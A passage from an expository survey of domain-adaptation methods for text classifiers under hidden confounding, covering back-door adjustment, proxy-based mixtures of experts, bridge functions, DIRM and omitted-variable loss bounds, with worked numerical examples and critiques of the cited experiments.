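The claim that causal fine-tuning (CFT) outperforms black-box baselines is based on comparisons with four of them: a linear layer on frozen BERT, standard fine-tuning, SWA and WiSE-FT. CFT clearly beats the linear layer, beats standard fine-tuning and WiSE-FT when the shift is large, and has no demonstrated advantage over SWA. The comparisons exclude IRM and group DRO because the benchmarks have only one training domain and no group labels.

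That is a good reason to leave them out of a like-for-like comparison. But Yu and colleagues inserted the cues themselves, so they know the group of every review. Running group DRO or group subsampling with those labels would have shown how much of the loss is recoverable when the cue is known. BERT trained on the same reviews without any cue would have been another useful reference point. Without either result, we cannot tell whether 49.2 is close to the ceiling or, as seems more likely, far below it.

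JTT and Feng and colleagues' IMO would also have fitted the setting, since neither needs several domains or group labels for training.

Yu and colleagues defend the narrow scope of their tests by arguing that confounders in deployed systems are usually unobserved, so an experiment meant to isolate one mechanism has to build it in. They chose not to have a language model write biased reviews because this would be expensive and hard to reproduce, since every seed and every level of agreement would need a new version of the dataset. They leave other mechanisms and broader datasets to future work. There is no result yet for CFT on a natural shift between platforms or on any encoder other than BERT.

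## Using proxies, observed confounders and error bounds

Causal fine-tuning uses no data on the confounder. The more such data a practitioner has, the fewer assumptions they need. The easiest case is a confounder recorded for every training text, even if its value will be unknown at deployment.

### Back-door adjustment with a recorded confounder

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, replace the usual prediction with an average over the recorded confounder z:

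p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z)

If the company had recorded each shopper's type in training, this formula would give "Does the job" the interventional prediction of 60%. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Represent each text by the words it contains, and add two features for z. The feature for the text's own value of z equals a number v, and the other equals 0.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the labels, with a penalty on large coefficients.
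3. Set p(z) to the share of training texts with each value of z.
4. For a new text, compute the prediction once for each value of z and average the results with weights p(z).

The choice of v matters because words that reflect the confounder duplicate the information in z. With a large v, a small coefficient on z has a large effect, so the penalty shifts the shared effect onto z, and step 4 then averages it out. If z is the platform in the running example and the penalty is light, about 1/(1 + v²) of the tag's effect stays on the tag in the text, which is half at v = 1 and 1% at v = 10.

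Landeiro and Culotta tested this on 6,000 Twitter users, predicting whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They sampled training and test sets with different correlations between gender and city, and measured the shift as the difference between the two. For shifts of 0.6 or more in either direction, the version with v = 10 beat plain logistic regression by about 20 points and the version with v = 1 by about 15. With no shift, it lost at most about 2 points. Coefficients on words such as "makeup" and "bestie" fell almost to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" stayed important.

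Group subsampling worked about as well as the other methods on the Twitter data under strong shift. On IMDb film reviews, with horror as the confounder, it scored about ten points below them because positive reviews of horror films are rare, so subsampling left little data.

Landeiro and Culotta also studied naturally occurring shifts. They predicted US Congress members' party from tweets, with healthcare as a confounding topic, and tested on later tweets. As the correlation between party and topic changed by up to 0.4, plain logistic regression's F1 fell from 0.785 to 0.64. At that point, the adjusted model was about 8 points better.

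These controlled tests change the association between label and confounder, so p(y | x, z) changes too. But the sampling does not alter how people with a given label and confounder write. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds change only by an amount that depends on z, so the weights on the words remain valid. The adjusted prediction isn't exactly right after the shift, but it no longer depends heavily on the old association.

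A practitioner can check several things before using the method:

- **Whether both labels occur with every value of z.** In speeches from one Canadian parliament, every Liberal was in government and every Conservative in opposition. The adjustment did worse than subsampling until the training set included about 58 examples from a later parliament in which the roles had reversed.
- **Whether the records of z are accurate.** On the Twitter data, adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 with correct gender labels, but the gain shrank as the researchers flipped more labels at random.
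- **Whether the text reflects z at all.** Adjusting for gender in Yelp reviews slightly reduced F1. A classifier trained to guess the reviewer's gender from the review reached only 0.64, so there was little to correct.

One can also choose v without data from the new domain by resampling the training data to imitate different shifts, but no check of this kind can show that z is the only confounder. The experiments used word features and logistic regression, so they don't show how well the adjustment would work with a fine-tuned encoder, which can adapt its features to the confounder.

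### A proxy and a mixture of experts

A company that never recorded shopper types may still have a proxy, such as whether the shopper returned an earlier order. Prashant and colleagues use a proxy to estimate the hidden class behind each input, and then combine several predictors:

1. Train an encoder that gives each input a probability of belonging to each hidden class, together with a table of how the proxy is distributed in each class. The encoder and table together have to predict the proxy. A penalty on the table helps to choose between solutions that fit equally well.
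2. Use the class probabilities as the gate of a mixture of experts, a model that averages several predictors with weights that depend on the input. Train one expert per hidden class, with all layers shared except the last.
3. At deployment, estimate from unlabelled inputs how common each class has become. Adjust the gate and leave the experts fixed.

The adjustment in step 3 multiplies each class probability by a ratio and rescales the results to add up to 1:

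p_new(z | x) ∝ p_train(z | x) · p_new(z) / p_train(z)

We can estimate the new shares from how often a rule flags reviews. Suppose the rule flags 80% of easy-going shoppers' reviews and 20% of demanding shoppers' reviews. If it flags 26% of reviews on the new platform, easy-going shoppers must write 10% of the platform's reviews, because 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

Suppose that easy-going shoppers make up 90% of all shoppers in training and 10% at deployment, and that both types write "Does the job" equally often. The trained model predicts 84%. Step 3 changes the gate from 90% easy-going to 10%, which lowers the prediction to 36%, the correct value. The method can handle this change in the mix of shoppers, but not a change in how they write. In the earlier version of the example, the overall mix stayed at half and half while the shoppers' writing habits changed, so the correct ratio is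 1 for both types and the prediction would stay at 84%.

The method needs no deployment data during training, but it does adapt to the new domain in the sense that it needs a batch of unlabelled inputs before it can adjust the gate.

### What the gate requires

Prashant and colleagues assume that the confounder has a finite number of values and that the proxy has at least as many. The proxy's distribution under each confounder value must not be a weighted sum of its distributions under the other values. Given the confounder, the proxy must also be independent of the text and the label. A reviewer's earlier return of another product might satisfy this condition, but a return of the reviewed product would not, because dissatisfaction affects both the return and the rating. Finally, every confounder value present at deployment must have occurred in training.

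Their "weak overlap" assumption requires that for each class there is some input from which that class is at least η likely, where η is above one half. The largest error in the gate's probabilities is then of order

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This expression is 2 at η = 0.6, which guarantees nothing, and about 0.01 at η = 0.99. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of features grows, provided each feature adds information about the class. This is plausible for text, because the assumption requires only one unmistakable text per class, even though most reviews could leave the shopper's type uncertain.

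The theorem covers the gate but not the experts. For the text "Does the job", the gate is 90% easy-going and 84% of the labels are positive. Two experts predicting 90% and 30% would fit these figures, as would two experts both predicting 84%. If the gate changes to 10% easy-going, the first pair's combined prediction falls to 36%, while the second pair's stays at 84%. The labels for this text can't distinguish the two pairs, and the experts, as described, are trained without the proxy. The shared layers may help by carrying over what each expert learned from clearer texts, but that requires a further assumption.

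Practitioners can check how well the hidden classes predict the proxy on held-out data, which is also how Prashant and colleagues choose the number of classes. Practitioners can't directly check whether the hidden classes are discrete or whether the proxy satisfies the independence assumption.

### Experiments on census data

Prashant and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and US census data. A second version of the task replaces the proxy with several training domains, only one of which needs labels. The baselines included ProxyDA, the method from *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024). The table shows accuracy after the shift.

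| Task | Hidden confounder | ERM | Best other baseline | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with a proxy | Three classes | 48.4% | 52.3% (V-REx) | 89.6% |
| Synthetic, several domains | Three classes | 46.6% | 49.0% (V-REx) | 81.1% |
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% (V-REx) | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Age | 77.6% | 78.0% (IRM) | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | 55.2% | 56.2% (IRM) | 65.8% |
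| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% (ProxyDA) | 88.3% |
| Same address as last year | State | 75.5% | 75.1% (IRM) | 75.8% |

The method has the highest score on every task, but its lead on the last task is smaller than the variation between runs. The employment, insurance and commute tasks tested an extreme shift, in which the smaller group's share rose from 5% in training to 95% in testing. Only the employment task used real proxies, which were public insurance coverage and independent living. For insurance and commuting, the researchers generated a proxy that matched the confounder 80% and 95% of the time.

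The comparison with ProxyDA is weak because that method needs both a proxy and several domains, and the researchers replaced whichever was missing with random noise. None of the tasks involves text, so it is unknown whether a gate on top of BERT could recover a hidden trait of the writer.

### Concepts and bridge functions

Earlier proxy methods require more data. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, use a proxy and a "concept", a variable through which the input is related to the label within each hidden class. For a review, the concept might be a set of ratings for quality, price and delivery. From the way these variables vary together in training, the method recovers the hidden classes up to their names. It then applies the same kind of reweighting as Prashant and colleagues:

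q(y | x) ∝ Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u)

Here p refers to training and q to deployment. If the training data already record u, the formula needs only unlabelled texts from the new domain, not a proxy or a concept. A company that has recorded shopper types could therefore go beyond back-door adjustment. In the example above, where the population shifts, the formula gives the correct deployment value of 36%.

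The main recovery result treats every variable as discrete, including the input, which is impractical for whole reviews because almost every review is unique. For continuous inputs, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fit a latent-variable model instead.

Tsai and colleagues avoid recovering the hidden classes. They look for a bridge function, a function of the proxy whose average reproduces the label average, whatever the mix of hidden classes. With several labelled training domains, the bridge m has to satisfy, in every domain r,

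E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) · P_r(w | x)

where w is a value of the proxy. The prediction for a new domain uses the same m with that domain's proxy distribution.

The two training domains C and D from the earlier example show how this works. "Does the job" is positive 87% of the time in C and 81% in D. Suppose that 80% of easy-going shoppers and 20% of demanding ones have a loyalty card. Among people who write this review, 77% have a card in C and 71% in D. The company sees only these four shares, which give two equations:

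- 0.77 · m(card) + 0.23 · m(no card) = 0.87
- 0.71 · m(card) + 0.29 · m(no card) = 0.81

The solution is m(card) = 1.1 and m(no card) = 0.1, values that need not be probabilities. On the new platform, 26% of the people who write this review have a card, so the prediction is 0.26 × 1.1 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 36%. The prediction is correct even though the company never learned the shoppers' types. The method works here whether the population or its writing habits changed, because the company observes the card together with the text on the new platform.

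However, small errors can change the prediction a lot, because the method extrapolates from a 6-point difference in card ownership between C and D to a platform another 45 points away. If the positive share in D had come out at 82% instead of 81%, the prediction would have been about 45%.

| Method | Training data | Data from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Landeiro and Culotta | Labels and the confounder | None |
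| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | Labels and a proxy | Unlabelled inputs |
| Prashant and colleagues, several domains | One labelled domain and unlabelled inputs from others | Unlabelled inputs |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Labels, a proxy and a concept | Unlabelled inputs |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Labels, a proxy and a concept | Unlabelled inputs, the proxy and the concept |
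| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | Several labelled domains with a proxy | Unlabelled inputs and the proxy |

Tsai and colleagues' method can handle a continuous confounder when a concept is available. Without one, their full guarantee requires a discrete confounder and at least as many training domains as the confounder has values. They also assume completeness, meaning the observed variables must vary enough to reveal any change in the confounder. A practitioner can check whether the proxy's distribution differs between domains and whether the equations are close to having no unique solution, but has to assume that the proxy relates to the confounder in the same way on the new platform.

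### Several training domains and no proxy

Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, use several labelled training domains without a proxy or any data from the new domain. Their argument starts with a regression in which a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. The errors of the true causal predictor are then correlated with its inputs, so changing its coefficients could lower the loss. IRM would reject this predictor because it requires a slope of zero in every domain. If the hidden influence is additive and equally strong in every domain, the slope is non-zero but the same everywhere. Their method, DIRM, penalises differences between the slopes:

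minimise (average loss over domains) + λ · Varianceₑ(∇_β Rᵉ)

Here ∇_β Rᵉ is the gradient of the loss in domain e with respect to the final predictor's parameters β. V-REx has the same form but compares the losses themselves.

In a small regression whose correct coefficients were 0 and 1, ERM estimated 0.91 and −1.02, IRM 0.75 and −0.76, V-REx 0.14 and 0.62, and the equal-slope condition 0.01 and 0.95. The printed equations can't have produced these figures, because they make the outcome zero whenever the confounder is switched on. This is presumably a misprint, but it makes the example hard to verify.

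The main tests used medical data. In the pneumonia test, the cue was the hospital that supplied each X-ray. One hospital supplied 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the two training domains, but 10% of those in the test set. In the test on survival after heart failure, the researchers removed the patients' age from the data to create a hidden confounder. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Pneumonia from X-rays | Parkinson's disease from speech | Survival from health records |
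|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.7% | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Group DRO | 53.0% | 69.9% | 75.2% |
| DANN | 57.7% | 51.4% | 73.8% |
| IRM | 58.6% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| V-REx | 57.7% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| DIRM | 63.1% | 72.4% | 77.6% |

DIRM's clearest lead is on pneumonia. It is 2 points ahead of IRM on survival, the task with a deliberately hidden confounder, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

The running example shows what can happen when the assumed structure is wrong. Suppose a linear model predicts labels from the words and the tag, all coded as +1 or −1. Equal slopes in A and B require a weight of 0 on the tag and 1.67 on the words. The predicted labels are right 80% of the time in every domain, but the mean squared error is 1.78, worse than the 1.00 from predicting zero for every review. The average loss in DIRM's objective counteracts this unless λ is very large.

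Bellot and van der Schaar's robustness guarantee covers weighted combinations of the training domains, including those with negative weights, as in V-REx. A practitioner can compare the slopes across training domains, but has to assume that the next shift is in a direction in which those domains already differ.

### Bounding the effect of omitted variables

Even with a single labelled domain and no proxy, it may be possible to estimate how badly a classifier could do. Lin and colleagues bound the loss under a shift in omitted variables. These include facts outside the text, such as the writer's intentions, and information in the text that the representation does not capture. The method uses unlabelled texts from the target domain, so it is domain adaptation.

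Let h be the representation of a text and ℓ the classifier's loss on it. The method first corrects for the visible part of the shift:

L_s = E_source[α(h) · (ℓ − g(h))] + E_target[g(h)]

The weight α(h) is how many times more common a representation is in the target domain than in the source, and g(h) is the loss expected from the representation. If the representation captured every relevant variable, L_s would equal the true target loss L as long as either α or g was correct. With omitted variables, the error satisfies

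(L_s − L)² ≤ ρ² · C_Y² · C_D² · σ² · ν²

| Term | Meaning | Can the data estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | Mean squared error when the representation predicts the loss | Yes, with labelled source texts |
| ν² | Average of α(h)² in the source, which is 1 if there is no visible shift | Yes, with texts from both domains |
| C_Y² | Share of σ² that the omitted variables would explain | No |
| C_D² | Proportion by which the omitted variables would increase ν² | No |
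| ρ | Correlation between what the omitted variables add to the expected loss and to the weights | No |

Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation and square it again in the bound, but the algebra requires an ordinary correlation. Their worst-case loss adds ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν to L, but L is unknown. They seem to have meant L_s, which can be estimated.

For "Does the job", suppose that easy-going shoppers again write 90% of these reviews in the source and 10% in the target. The text is the same in both domains, so no shift is visible, and L_s for the 84% prediction is its source loss, 0.44. The data give σ = 0.61 and ν = 1. Someone who knew the shopper types could calculate C_Y = 0.49, C_D = 2.67 and a correlation of 1 in absolute value. Multiplying these three gives 1.31, so the worst-case loss is 0.44 + 1.31 × 0.61 = 1.24, which equals the true deployment loss. But the company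 doesn't know that the multiplier is 1.31. If it assumed 0.5, it would calculate a worst case of only 0.74.

Both ρ and C_Y are at most 1, but C_D has no upper limit, so the data alone give no finite bound. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparing a simpler representation with a richer one. They treat features from MPNet, a pretrained encoder, as the full information and calculate how much the simpler representation omits. This can reveal information lost from the text, but reveals little about facts that were never in it.

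### Text experiments with the bound

Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss, a form of DRO in which the set of possible target distributions depends on the assumed strength of the omitted variables. They compared this with minimising L_s alone, mostly using linear models on features derived from word lists.

In a partly synthetic test, the source was Amazon reviews of musical instruments and the target was reviews of office products. The label was a number generated from ten known text features, and the researchers hid a random subset of these from the model in each of 100 runs. Because they knew which features were hidden, they could calculate the true ρ · C_Y · C_D. The advantage over minimising L_s grew as this product increased.

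With real labels, they tried 11 values of the product on two datasets:

- **EmoBank** contains sentences that readers rated from negative to positive. The source sentences had positive intended emotion and the target sentences negative. The improvement was greatest at a product of about 0.8.
- **Hate Speech** contains comments labelled as hateful or not, with Reddit as the source and Gab as the target. The improvement was greatest at about 0.06.

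On both datasets, larger values eventually made performance worse. Lin and colleagues show the size of the gains only in plots. They infer that omitted variables matter much more in EmoBank, where the writer's intention is not fully visible in the text. The difference between 0.8 and 0.06 also means a value suited to one dataset could be far too cautious for another. Finding these peaks required target labels, which a company would not have when training the classifier.

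If some target labels are available, the bound can be used to infer the product instead of assuming it. Lin and colleagues increased the assumed product until the worst-case performance matched the observed performance of GPT-4.1 on altered mathematics problems. The required values were much larger when the changes affected a problem's logic than when they were mostly superficial. A company could do the same with a small labelled sample from a new platform. It could measure the loss on that platform directly, but the inferred value might help it choose a plausible range for the next platform.
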